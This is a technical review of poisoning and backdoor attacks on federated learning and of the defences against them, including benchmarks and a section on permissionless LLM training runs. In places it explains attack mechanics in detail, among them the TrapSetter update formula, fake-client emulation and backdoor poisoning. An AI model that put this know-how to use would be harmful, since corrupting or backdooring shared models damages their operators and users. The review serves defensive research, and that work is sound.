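Tests usually change either the attackers' behaviour or the honest data. Zhang and colleagues, and Dorfman and colleagues in their experiments on DynaBRO, let attackers switch behaviour while honest clients kept the same datasets. Choi and colleagues changed the honest data in their tests of SLVR, but the attackers did not time their behaviour to match the shift. Results from the two kinds of test can't simply be added together, because an attacker can choose to become active while honest clients' data is changing.

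Suppose ten clinics change scanners in the same round that five attackers begin sending a constant offset of the same size. Over the next ten rounds, the clinics have an average FLDetector score of 1.5, as in the earlier example. The attackers' score is also 1.5 just after the switch, but it falls to 0.5 by the tenth round because their constant updates add no further error. A threshold low enough to catch the attackers at the start also flags all ten clinics. If the server waits for more evidence, the attackers' scores fall below those of every honest client.

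A shorter window would clear the clinics of suspicion sooner, but it would also discard the evidence of the attackers' switch sooner. The lag calculation for running averages shows the same conflict between reducing noise and keeping up with change. Independent information could help, such as a test on trusted recent data or updates from known honest clients that have also bought the new scanner. Without it, a sudden change in a client's updates doesn't show whether the cause is an attack or a legitimate change such as new equipment.

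## Measurements under deployment conditions

Many of the simulations described so far gave the attacker a fifth or more of the clients. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with a quarter of its clients would control about 250 million phones. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) used this example in *Back to the Drawing Board* to argue that research on poisoning no longer reflected deployed systems. The team, half of it from Google, concluded that simple defences with low overhead are enough in practice.

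### Which attackers are realistic

Shejwalkar and colleagues classify untargeted attackers by whether they alter updates or only training data, whether they can see the current model, and whether they act once or keep adapting. They consider two of the eight combinations practical. In the first, the attacker plants false data on devices before training starts and never sees the model. In the second, the attacker breaks into devices, reads the current model whenever the server selects one of them, and writes a new malicious update each time. They estimate that the first attacker controls at most 0.1% of clients and the second at most 0.01%. These limits come from surveys and discussions among specialists, not from counts of compromised devices.

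The lower limit for model poisoning is based on cost. At about $25 for a cheap phone, 0.01% of Gboard's installations would cost $2.5 million and 25% would cost $6.25 billion, and the attacker would still have to gain full control of each phone's operating system. An attacker could instead rent infected phones or compromise a popular app, but would still have to evade anti-malware software and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that someone with this much access could steal passwords or commit bank fraud instead. An insider at the company that makes the app might reach a much larger share of clients, but would probably control the server too.

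They also consider model poisoning impractical when the clients are organisations. The attacker would have to stay inside a bank's or hospital's systems for a long time, or the organisation itself would have to break its contract. This is a good argument against expecting malicious clients, but a Byzantine client may simply be faulty, for example if one hospital out of ten has a software bug.

### Results with few malicious clients

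Shejwalkar and colleagues divided the FEMNIST handwritten characters among 34,000 simulated clients, shopping records among 5,000 and CIFAR-10 among 1,000. The server selected 25 or 50 clients per round. They also designed a stronger attack, projected gradient ascent. A malicious client trains its model to increase the loss, scales the resulting update to the average length of honest clients' updates, and then searches for the length that does the most damage under the server's aggregation rule.

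No attack within the practical limits reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point against norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. Even with 1% malicious clients, the loss was below one point in most tests. Even after 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious clients, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and norm clipping had lost less than five points. These tests predate PoisonedFL, which defeated norm clipping with about 5% fake clients. Under clipping, the attackers' combined influence is proportional to their share of clients, so at 0.1% it would be about 50 times weaker than at 5%.

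Norm clipping also took the least computation of the three. Multi-Krum has to compare every pair of updates, or 12.5 million pairs for a round with 5,000 clients. The more elaborate rules did not always protect better, since the trimmed mean did worse than norm clipping on FEMNIST with 10% malicious clients. Limiting the number of examples per client helped a great deal against data poisoning. The strongest attacks used 20,000 to 50,000 false examples per malicious client, while honest clients had about 20 to 50.

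The paper's most surprising claim is that plain averaging is also safe, even though one client can set a mean to any value. Its figures for this are inconsistent. In the introduction, FEMNIST accuracy falls from 83.4% to 73.4% when 0.01% of clients poison the model, but in the results section the loss is about two points. For data poisoning at 0.1%, the loss is two points in the introduction and about five in the results section.

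Shejwalkar and colleagues measured damage by comparing the best accuracy that the model reached in any round, with and without the attack. They note that under plain averaging a single selected attacker "prevents any further learning". In the FEMNIST test, an attacker share of 0.01% is about three clients, and the chance that the server selects at least one of them during 500 rounds is 89%. The small reported drop in accuracy therefore probably reflects how well the model did before the first malicious update arrived.

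Larger rounds make this worse. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention rounds of up to 5,000 clients. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, a round of that size has a 39% chance of including at least one attacker, and the server would almost certainly select one within ten rounds. A server that tested every new model and discarded the ruined ones could still use about 61% of its rounds, but such testing is itself a defence. The result for norm clipping is much more convincing than the one for plain averaging.

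Percentages this low are also impossible in small pools. With 1,000 clients, as in the CIFAR-10 test, 0.01% is a tenth of a client. The smallest nonzero share of attackers in a real pool of that size is 0.1%, or one client.

### The 2026 measurement

Chen and colleagues took up the same complaint five years later and built TFLlib, a framework for testing attacks under more realistic conditions. It covers two datasets each of images (CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST), text (film reviews and news articles) and tables (shopping records and hospital discharge records). The server uses federated averaging without any defence, and training lasts 2,000 rounds for images and 500 for text and tables.

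In the practical setting, clients have different mixtures of labels, slower devices train for fewer passes over their data, and clients with poor connections are more likely to lose their updates before the server combines them. In the ideal setting, devices and connections are perfect and clients have similar data, except on FEMNIST, which keeps its natural division by writer. In the practical threat model, the server selects malicious clients at random, as it does all other clients. Malicious clients may share information, but they can't see honest clients' updates or scale up their own.

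| | Earlier research, according to Shejwalkar and colleagues | Shejwalkar and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | 50 to 100 | 1,000 to 34,000 | 100 |
| Selected per round | all | 25 or 50 | 10 |
| Malicious share | 20% to 50% | 0.01% or 0.1%, with higher shares for comparison | 1% to 10% |

The smallest share of malicious clients that Chen and colleagues tested was 1%, or one client out of 100. That is a hundred times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for model poisoning. TFLlib is therefore more realistic about devices and connections than earlier work, but not about the number of clients.

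Its main improvement is in how it measures damage. Let $a_t$ be the accuracy in round $t$ without an attack, $\hat a_t$ the accuracy with one, and $W$ the last 10% of rounds. The damage from an untargeted attack is

$$\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{t \in W}(a_t - \hat a_t)$$

and the standard deviation of $a_t - \hat a_t$ over the same rounds shows how stable it is. Suppose a model has 80% accuracy until round 480 of 500, when an attack reduces it to 10% for the last 20 rounds. By best accuracy, the attack did nothing. By final accuracy, it cost 70 points. Chen and colleagues' measure gives 28 points, with a standard deviation of 34, which tells the operator that the damage is large and recent or intermittent. For backdoors, they average the attack's success rate in the same way and also report accuracy on normal inputs, because an attack that visibly ruins the model is easy to notice.

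The published results cover only backdoors and are given as plots. The untargeted attacks were left out because that part was incomplete. In the ideal setting, several backdoors worked almost every time on many of the datasets. In the practical setting, the results depended heavily on the data. On the hospital records, an attack that targets rare inputs remained effective, while three others, including model replacement, had much lower success rates at every share of malicious clients. Several attacks still worked well on CIFAR-10, the film reviews and the news articles.

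A larger share of malicious clients didn't always make the attack more successful. On the shopping records, a backdoor split among several clients had a high success rate at one share but lower rates at others. Where the rate was high, accuracy on normal inputs collapsed, so an operator would have noticed a problem.

Model replacement may have performed poorly because it depends on scaling up the malicious update, which the practical threat model rules out. The published comparison changes data, devices and connections together, so it can't show which of them weakened the attacks. It does support the claim that an attack's success in an ideal simulation doesn't reliably predict its success elsewhere. It provides much less evidence about untargeted poisoning, for which the work of Shejwalkar and colleagues remains the better source.

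### How often attackers take part

Chen and colleagues argue that random selection makes sustained attacks almost impossible. If the server selects 10% of clients per round, they calculate, an attack over five consecutive rounds has a probability of $0.1^5$, or 0.001%. This is the chance that the server selects one particular client five times in a row. An attacker with several clients needs only one of them in each round. With ten malicious clients out of 100 and ten selected, the chances are

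$$1 - \binom{90}{10}\Big/\binom{100}{10} \approx 0.67, \qquad 0.67^5 \approx 0.13$$

The attacker therefore takes part in 67% of rounds. The chance that it takes part in all of any given five rounds is 13%, about 13,000 times the 0.001% from the first calculation. An attacker who waits will take part in five rounds in a row after about 20 rounds on average. The 0.001% figure is correct only if a single client is malicious, which is the lowest share that Chen and colleagues tested.

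At the much lower shares of malicious clients in *Back to the Drawing Board*, the number of clients selected per round matters most. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, selecting an attacker in five consecutive rounds is practically impossible with 50 clients per round and has about a 1% chance with 5,000. But an attack doesn't need consecutive rounds if it always pushes the model in the same direction, as PoisonedFL does.

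In a second example, Chen and colleagues calculate that an attacker must control 71 of the 100 clients to have a 99% chance of controlling at least four of the ten selected in a round. The exact figure is 69, because the server doesn't select the same client twice in a round. But a 99% chance is a very strict requirement. With 20 malicious clients, about one round in nine includes at least four of them, and the attacker can behave honestly in the others. Against plain averaging, which Chen and colleagues tested, the attacker doesn't need four malicious clients in a round.

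### Fake clients

Both critiques treat controlling many clients as expensive because the attacker has to break into real devices. *MPAF* (2022) replies that an attacker can create clients instead. Free emulators run Android on an ordinary computer and give the attacker full control, with no anti-malware software to evade. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024), which Houmansadr co-wrote, also says fake clients are cheaper than compromised ones. Xie and colleagues add that existing tools can create fake clients automatically.

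This reply depends on whether the server would accept the fake accounts. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems block them. If an attacker can run millions of fake accounts, they say, the company should improve its checks on devices before it uses federated learning. Android had such a check, SafetyNet, which let apps test whether they were running on a genuine, unmodified device. Shejwalkar and colleagues also cite a news report that Facebook had shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts in 2019. This shows that people create fake accounts in enormous numbers and that a large company can find many of them, but it doesn't show how many Facebook missed.

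The evidence on cost is thin on both sides. One side cites a rough hardware price of $25 per phone, and the other argues that fake clients are cheap because emulators are easy to obtain. Neither measures what it costs to get a client into a deployed system and keep it there. The 0.01% limit seems plausible for a keyboard that accepts only verified devices. A small app without such checks could face a malicious majority created on a few computers, so its operator shouldn't rely on either percentage.

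### What platforms offer

Chen and colleagues' table lists a defence against poisoning for only three of its 14 platforms: IBM's, Alibaba's and Flower, which began as an academic project. Some of the 14 are only simulators, and the table doesn't record which options users switch on.

All three list Krum, which is an odd choice for phones. In a test by Shejwalkar and colleagues with 1,000 clients, uneven data and no attack, Krum reached 46.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while averaging, norm clipping and the trimmed mean all reached 86.6%. Operators who tried Krum and lost 40 points of accuracy would have good reason to go back to averaging.

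The table may also understate existing protection. Twelve of the platforms list differential privacy. The kind that protects whole clients limits how much any one client can change the model, so an operator who uses it for privacy also gets some protection from oversized updates.

### Updates the server cannot see

The table also lists secure aggregation for four of the nine industrial platforms. It hides individual updates from the server to protect privacy, because an attacker who sees an update can sometimes reconstruct the data behind it. Secret sharing is one way to hide the updates. Suppose three computers, called nodes, add up the updates, and all arithmetic keeps only the last two digits. A client with the value 7 splits it into 34, 85 and 88, which add up to 207 and so count as 7. It sends one number to each node. A second client splits 5 into 61, 20 and 24 and does the same. The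 nodes' totals are 95, 5 and 12, which add up to 112 and so count as 12, the correct total. The first two numbers in each split are random, so no node can work out either client's value from what it received.

The median, Krum, clustering and FLDetector all need individual updates, so a server that has access only to their sum can't use these methods in their ordinary form. Norm clipping has the same problem, because the server can tell clients to clip their own updates but can't verify that they did.

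One solution is for clients to prove that their updates are acceptable. In a zero-knowledge proof, a client convinces the server that a statement such as "my update is no longer than 2" is true, without revealing anything else. RoFL, EIFFeL and ELSA, three systems from 2022 and 2023, use checks of this general kind. According to Choi and colleagues, such systems support only simple conditions on one update at a time, and EIFFeL needs public data to set its limits.

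In Choi and colleagues' own system, SLVR, the nodes check the updates. Clients split both their updates and a few of their training examples among the nodes, which can calculate with the pieces without putting them together. The nodes first check whether an update is shorter than a fixed multiple of the median length, then measure how much it changes accuracy on examples from a panel of other clients. They multiply the update by the result, a hidden 1 or 0, before adding it to the total. Nobody learns which updates failed, which protects honest clients but also prevents the server from building a record of clients that fail repeatedly.

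Malicious clients can also serve on the panels. Each panel has 21 members, and the nodes drop the five highest and five lowest scores before averaging the rest. With ten attackers among 100 clients, about one panel in 190 includes more than five attackers. They can then shift the average by about 0.09 or more, which is a lot late in training, when an honest update barely changes accuracy.

Choi and colleagues tested this threat by having malicious panel members give the maximum score to every malicious update and the minimum to every honest one. The attackers also knew the checks and designed their updates to pass them. The table shows accuracy after 500 rounds with 10% malicious clients. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

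| Check | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, with a limit based on the median | 88.3% | 70.9% | 19.8% | 21.8% |
| Length, with a limit based on public data | 45.4% | 58.3% | 18.9% | 12.2% |
| Distance from an update computed on public data | 96.5% | 79.8% | 30.8% | 29.1% |
| Similarity to the previous combined update | 86.3% | 71.4% | 43.1% | 22.1% |
| SLVR | 97.4% | 83.0% | 83.6% | 73.3% |

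Against simpler attacks, such as reversed updates or swapped labels, all five checks kept CIFAR-10 accuracy between 77% and 80%, so a test with only those attacks would have shown no reason to use SLVR. How much protection a server needs depends mostly on how many attackers can get in. The length limits failed here with 10% malicious clients, which doesn't contradict Shejwalkar and colleagues' finding that norm clipping is sufficient with 1% or fewer.

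Choi and colleagues tested drifting data in a different configuration, with SLVR's length check switched off. Clients that moved from MNIST to house numbers sent much longer updates, and checks based on public data rejected all of them. With the length check on, SLVR might also have rejected many of these updates, because its limit depends on the median and most clients still had the old data. The tests therefore don't show that a single configuration can handle both strong attackers and changing data.

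SLVR is also slow. With ResNet-18, an image network of about 11 million parameters, and only ten clients, the accuracy check took 262 seconds over a simulated local network and 2,085 seconds (35 minutes) over a simulated wide-area one. At the slower speed, this check alone would take 12 days over 500 rounds. With 20 clients, it took 58 minutes per round. With a much smaller network and ten clients, it took just under two minutes. Choi and colleagues ran all the nodes on one laptop and expect parallel hardware to save a lot of time. But these timings are for nodes that follow the protocol, and the security guarantee holds only if fewer than half of the nodes are corrupt. The method could suit a few hospitals with a small model, but at this speed it isn't practical for thousands of phones.

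### Models trained by strangers

Since 2025, some projects have let strangers help train large language models over the internet, which gives attackers an opportunity. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) describes a live training run of a 1.2-billion-parameter model. Anyone could contribute without approval or identification, and a system called Gauntlet paid contributors in cryptocurrency according to how useful their updates were.

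In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used Gauntlet to train a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. A validator samples updates, measures how much each one lowers the loss on small batches of text, and keeps a ranking of participants over time. A participant gets a negative score if its update helps more on other text than on the text it was assigned, because it may have copied someone else's work. The system then scales the selected updates relative to their median norm so that no single update dominates.

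The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. LLaMA-2-70B, an older model of similar size that Meta trained in its own data centres, scored 65.6% but did slightly better on most of the other tests. These scores rule out severe untargeted damage, though not a backdoor or a loss of a point or two.

The run also had two advantages over a phone keyboard. The validator could see the text participants trained on, so it could test their updates directly. And each participant was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which makes honest participation expensive and impossible for an emulated phone. The run is good evidence that open participation can work with active checking, but it doesn't show that the checks would stop a determined attacker.

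*SENTINEL* (2026) deals with training in which each participant runs only some of the model's layers and passes intermediate results to the next, so a malicious participant can corrupt those results as well as the gradients. The paper tests a detection method against more than 75 attack configurations, but these are experiments, not attacks discovered in a running project.

### No documented incident

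As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of someone poisoning a deployed federated learning system through its clients' updates. The closest thing to such documentation is a book chapter by Sonawane, Shinde and colleagues (2025), *Real-World Case Studies of Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*. According to its abstract, the chapter draws on documented incidents, academic research and industry reports from healthcare, finance, connected devices and self-driving vehicles, but the abstract names no affected system and concerns data poisoning rather than model poisoning.

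This absence is reasonable evidence against frequent, spectacular attacks on well-known services. If attackers had repeatedly made a popular keyboard useless, its users would have complained. The absence also fits the argument that criminals have more profitable uses for a hacked phone.

The lack of publicly reported attacks is much weaker evidence against small or targeted attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that an operator whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85%, because there is no clean model to compare it with. A backdoor leaves accuracy on normal inputs almost unchanged, and secure aggregation hides the updates an investigator would want to examine. Companies that do find an attack may also keep it to themselves. If each attack independently had a one in 20 chance of becoming public, there would be about a 60% chance that none of ten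 attacks would become public.

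## Benchmarks and surveys: how the defences compare

Operators have no documented attack to learn from, so they have to choose a defence based on published tests, which often disagree. Xie and colleagues found that PoisonedFL made a CIFAR-10 model useless under Multi-Krum when about 17% of clients were fake. Shome and Eiers found Krum effective against the same attack on the same dataset, with 36% malicious clients. Both results may be correct. Krum and Multi-Krum are different rules, and Xie and colleagues simulated 1,440 clients and selected a tenth of them per round, while Shome and Eiers used 25 clients. The papers don't show which of these differences mattered.

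### Why results from separate papers can't be ranked

The share of malicious clients varies widely between papers. *Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2026) tests its method with 20 to 100 clients, of which 20% to 90% are malicious. *TinyGuard* (2026) uses 50 clients, of which 10% to 40% are malicious. One of the first paper's baselines is the geometric median, which breaks down once half the clients are malicious, so beating it at 90% proves little.

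Weak attacks can make almost any defence look robust. In the tests of *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2025), clients that swapped labels or sent random updates did little damage under any aggregation rule. Even plain averaging stayed close to perfect accuracy in most of the random-update tests, with up to 45% of clients malicious. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences and found that about 40% relied on simplistic attacks. About 30% used only MNIST, which Baruch and colleagues showed is harder to poison than CIFAR-10 when attackers make small shifts to their updates.

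Two aggregation rules can give identical results when there are few clients. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) reports the same results for the median and the trimmed mean with four clients. The two rules are equivalent in this case because trimming one value at each end leaves the middle two, and their average is the median. With six clients, the trimmed mean's prediction error was more than twice the median's (84.0 against 37.3).

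Implementation details also affect how defences perform. Many image networks store running statistics about their inputs alongside the trained parameters, and a defence that measures distances between updates can include or ignore these statistics. *SoK* (2026), a study of backdoor attacks, first included them and then left them out. After the change, the share of malicious updates that FLTrust accepted rose from about 26% to about 60%, while the backdoor became less successful under Multi-Krum. In the original version, which included the statistics, all 20 CIFAR-10 runs with FLAME stopped after six to eight rounds because the model's outputs were no longer valid numbers.

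Papers also measure success in different ways. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) describes two defences that accepted every malicious update but kept accuracy high by giving those updates little weight. They would rank well on accuracy but last on detection. A low backdoor success rate can also mislead. On one dataset in *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), a study of network intrusion detection, backdoors rarely worked against plain averaging, but only because the model was poor at its normal task.

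### How many runs are enough

A random seed fixes the chance events in a simulation, such as the initial model and the order of the data. Changing the seed can greatly change the result. In the stress tests of *When Does Trust Help?*, results varied by 0.10 to 0.31 between seeds, on a scale from 0 to 1. A pilot with three seeds showed a large, statistically significant gap between defences on one dataset, but the gap disappeared with six seeds.

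Krum is especially erratic because it uses a single client's update. Under one attack in the aircraft-engine study, its average prediction error over five seeds was about 24, with a 95% confidence interval from 12 to 36. Krum chose an honest client's update with some seeds and an attacker's with others.

Five seeds are too few for some statistical tests. The Wilcoxon test compares two methods seed by seed without assuming that the differences are normally distributed. If one method wins with all five seeds, the p-value is

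$$\frac{2}{2^5} = 0.0625$$

With five seeds, the lowest p-value the test can give is 0.0625, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The study of peer-relative screening got this value in all four comparisons. The minimum would be 0.031 with six seeds and 0.25 with three.

*Analysis of Federated Aggregation under Model Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Mazumdar, Rakesh and Samanta, 2026) compared five rules in a grid of 500 cells, but with a single seed and partly reconstructed records. If every rule ran in every setting, there were 100 settings, and five equally good rules would each win about 20 by chance. A rule that won 60 would probably be better on average. But a lead of a few points in one setting means little, because one seed gives no estimate of how much each result would vary. If all the runs also used the same data split, that split could favour the same rule throughout.

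### What a common framework fixes

Several groups have built shared test programs to remove some of these differences. *Blades* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2022) re-evaluated well-known attacks and defences in about 1,500 trials. *BackFed* (2025) re-evaluates published backdoor attacks and defences and reports previously unknown weaknesses in both.

ByzFL is a Python library for the same purpose. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) says that Blades can reproduce its own experiments but isn't designed for others to build on, although Blades' creators call it extensible. ByzFL includes ten robust rules, among them Multi-Krum, the geometric median, the trimmed mean and centred clipping. Users can apply one or more of four preparatory steps before these rules, including bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing.

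The attacks are reversed updates, swapped labels, inner-product manipulation and "A little is enough". For the last two, ByzFL can also choose the size of the shift in each round by trying a range of sizes and keeping the one that moves the aggregation rule's output farthest from the honest average. This removes a common source of unfairness, where researchers test their own defence against an attack whose size happens to suit it.

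ByzFL uses a single configuration file to set the number of clients, the attacks, the rules, the training settings and how the data is divided. The division can be random, or uneven to a chosen degree. One option draws each class's shares from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random proportions, whose parameter controls how uneven they are. Anyone with the file can repeat the experiment or change just one setting. The settings still have to be chosen well, because a badly tuned rule will lose in ByzFL as it would elsewhere.

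For each combination of rule, number of attackers and data split, ByzFL runs every attack and computes

$$\text{score} = \min_{\text{attacks } a}\ \max_{\text{rounds } t}\ \text{accuracy}_{a,t}$$

The score is the best accuracy the model reached under whichever attack did the most damage, so a rule can't score well by resisting only the attack it was designed for. González and colleagues give an example with ten honest clients, two attackers and very uneven data. The trimmed mean, applied after clipping and mixing, did well against the tuned version of "A little is enough" but worse against two other attacks, and its score is its accuracy under the most damaging of the three.

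The score misses any damage done after a model's accuracy peaks. If accuracy reaches 85% in round 50 and an attack has reduced it to 10% by round 100, the score for that attack is still 85%. The tuned attacks are also limited because they maximise the error in a single round. PoisonedFL showed that smaller changes in a consistent direction can do far more damage over a whole training run. ByzFL could therefore rank a rule highly even if it fails against an attack that builds up over many rounds. Its attacks also come from papers published in 2019 and 2020, and scores from two studies are comparable only if both used the same attacks.

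### No defence wins everywhere

Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, asked which defence an operator should choose when the attack is unknown. They trained models on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and sensor recordings of human activity, with 30 clients, uneven data and 100 rounds. Up to half the clients were malicious, and the attackers could see all clients' data. They measured damage as the difference in accuracy with and without the attack.

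No defence did best against every attack, and most failed against at least one. Centred clipping failed on all three datasets against relocated orthogonal perturbation, an attack designed around its clipping centre. DnC worked fairly well against most untargeted attacks on Fashion-MNIST but not against the backdoor attacks 3DFed and Neurotoxin. FreqFed, which clusters clients by the low-frequency part of their updates and averages the full updates in the largest cluster, failed against relocated orthogonal perturbation when just 10% of clients were malicious. Its clustering tends to group a small number of attackers with the honest clients. SignGuard did not reliably beat the much older Krum against reversed updates.

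Yue and colleagues therefore propose letting the server use several rules at once. In the first version, Hybrid-R, the server has a small trusted dataset $D_0$ of 100 examples. In every round it applies each of its rules $f_1, \dots, f_D$ to the updates $X_t$ and keeps the result with the lowest loss on the trusted data. Leaving out the server's learning rate, this is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + f_{j^*}(X_t), \qquad j^* = \arg\min_j\ \ell\big(w_t + f_j(X_t);\, D_0\big)$$

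The second version, Hybrid-NR, needs no trusted data. The server again applies all the rules, then uses FreqFed to combine their outputs as if they were client updates. In the formula, every rule in the first stage gets the same unfiltered updates, although Yue and colleagues compare the method to a series of filters, each of which gets cleaner input than the last. If most of the rules fail in a similar way, the bad outputs will form the largest cluster and FreqFed will keep them.

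Averaged over the attacks, both hybrids lost well under 10 points of accuracy, even with 30% to 50% malicious clients. They also did best when attackers used two methods at once or alternated between methods from round to round. FreqFed resisted Neurotoxin and inner-product manipulation separately but failed when half the attackers used one and half used the other. Mixing attacks didn't always help the attackers. Balance, which accepts updates close to one that the server computes on trusted data, lost more than 40 points to Neurotoxin alone and less than 40 when half the attackers used a different method.

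The extra computation is modest. On CIFAR-10, the hybrids took 1.3 to 1.6 seconds, compared with 0.25 to 0.41 for the single rules that Yue and colleagues timed, and the server could run the rules in parallel. A harder problem is that Krum, DnC and the trimmed mean all need to know the number of attackers, which is the kind of information the hybrids are supposed to do without. Trusted data didn't always help, since Hybrid-R could do worse than Hybrid-NR against Min-Max on CIFAR-10, perhaps because the server reused the same 100 examples in every round.

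### An attack on the hybrids

Yue and colleagues then attacked their own defence. In TrapSetter, each attacker first trains honestly to estimate the next shared model, $\tilde w$. It then searches nearby models and picks the one with the lowest accuracy on its own test data, which becomes the trap $\hat w$. The search covers a grid around $\tilde w$ with two axes, one along the honest update and one in a random direction, and it goes both ways along each. To pull a plain average of $n$ updates to the trap, each of the $f$ attackers sends

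$$u = \frac{1}{f}\Big[n(\hat w - w_t) - (n-f)(\tilde w - w_t)\Big]$$

Suppose a parameter is 0.50, honest training would move it to 0.53, and the trap is at 0.46. With 12 attackers among 30 clients, each sends (30 × (−0.04) − 18 × 0.03)/12 = −0.145, where the second term cancels the honest updates. This is about five times the size of an honest update. A single attacker would have to send −2.07, which is 69 times the size and easy to reject. The attackers also randomly vary the size of their updates and the distance to the trap to get past different rules.

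With 30% to 50% malicious clients, TrapSetter did 5 to 15 percentage points more damage to Hybrid-R than the other attacks did, and perhaps slightly more than that to Hybrid-NR. It consistently beat the other attacks on Fashion-MNIST and the activity data. A larger trusted dataset reduced the damage. TrapSetter isn't a stronger attack in general, since inner-product manipulation may work better against Krum or the trimmed mean. But a server that chooses among several aggregation rules clearly gives attackers a new target. These experiments test the defences under extreme conditions, so they don't predict how much damage the attack would do to a deployed system such as a phone keyboard.

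### What researchers rarely test

Raj and colleagues find that most studies use a single kind of uneven data, usually a simple imbalance of labels between clients, and test on images. Of the seven datasets their overview lists by name, five contain images and two contain text. Studies seldom combine several kinds of imbalance or systematically vary its degree, although the same defence can behave very differently when the data is split differently among clients. Research on attacks concentrates on backdoors, model poisoning and data poisoning. Raj and colleagues also say that several settings need more attention, including those where conditions change over time.

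Yue and colleagues similarly complain that most tests keep the same attack throughout training. Mapakshi, Akther and Stamp (2025), in *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning*, varied when attackers were active and found the most damage when they attacked throughout or in the later rounds. This makes sense, because honest training has less time to repair late damage. A benchmark in which attackers stop early would make every defence look more effective than it is.

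Benchmarks cover changing conditions only in part. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) compares eight schemes that all treat each round separately, so it can't show whether using information from earlier rounds helps. Yue et al. and Mapakshi et al. vary the attackers' behaviour over time. ByzFL and TFLlib (Chen et al.) can sample a subset of clients in each round. None of these five appears to let honest clients' data drift while attackers are active, or to replace departing clients with new ones. An operator who expects both attacks and drift therefore has no ranking of defences to consult.

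### Defences by what they need

Khan and colleagues sort defences by how they process updates, what information the server has and when the defence acts. The server's information is the best place for an operator to start, because it rules out many options. A server that uses secure aggregation can't run most of the methods in the table below without special cryptography, and one that rarely gets updates from the same phone twice can't keep client histories.

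| Defence | Information or help needed | Threats tested | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | a limit on length | oversized updates, few attackers | steady pushes in one direction |
| Median, trimmed mean | individual updates; for trimming, the malicious share | extreme and reversed updates | small shared shifts, uneven data |
| Krum, Multi-Krum | individual updates, number of attackers | large reversed updates | Min-Max; Krum also fails on uneven data without an attack |
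| Bucketing or mixing before a robust rule | individual updates, limit on attackers | standard attacks on very uneven data | guarantees weaken quickly as attackers increase |
| Worker momentum with a robust rule | clients that return often | small shifts that persist | attackers that take turns, drifting data |
| DynaBRO | extra gradients, limit on honest noise | attackers that switch between rounds | frequent switches within rounds; weak bounds for uneven data |
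| Clustering and outlier filters | individual updates | most single-round attacks | mixed attacks, groups of honest clients with new data |
| Client histories | identities, frequent participation | clients that attack in every round | constant offsets, honest clients whose data change |
| Trusted data or clients | a representative, current sample | malicious majorities | PoisonedFL (against FLTrust), unrepresentative samples |
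| Tests on other clients' data (SLVR) | client test data, secure computation | adaptive attackers and data shifts, separately | too slow for large models or many clients |
| Hybrid selection | several rules, sometimes trusted data | mixed and alternating attacks | TrapSetter |
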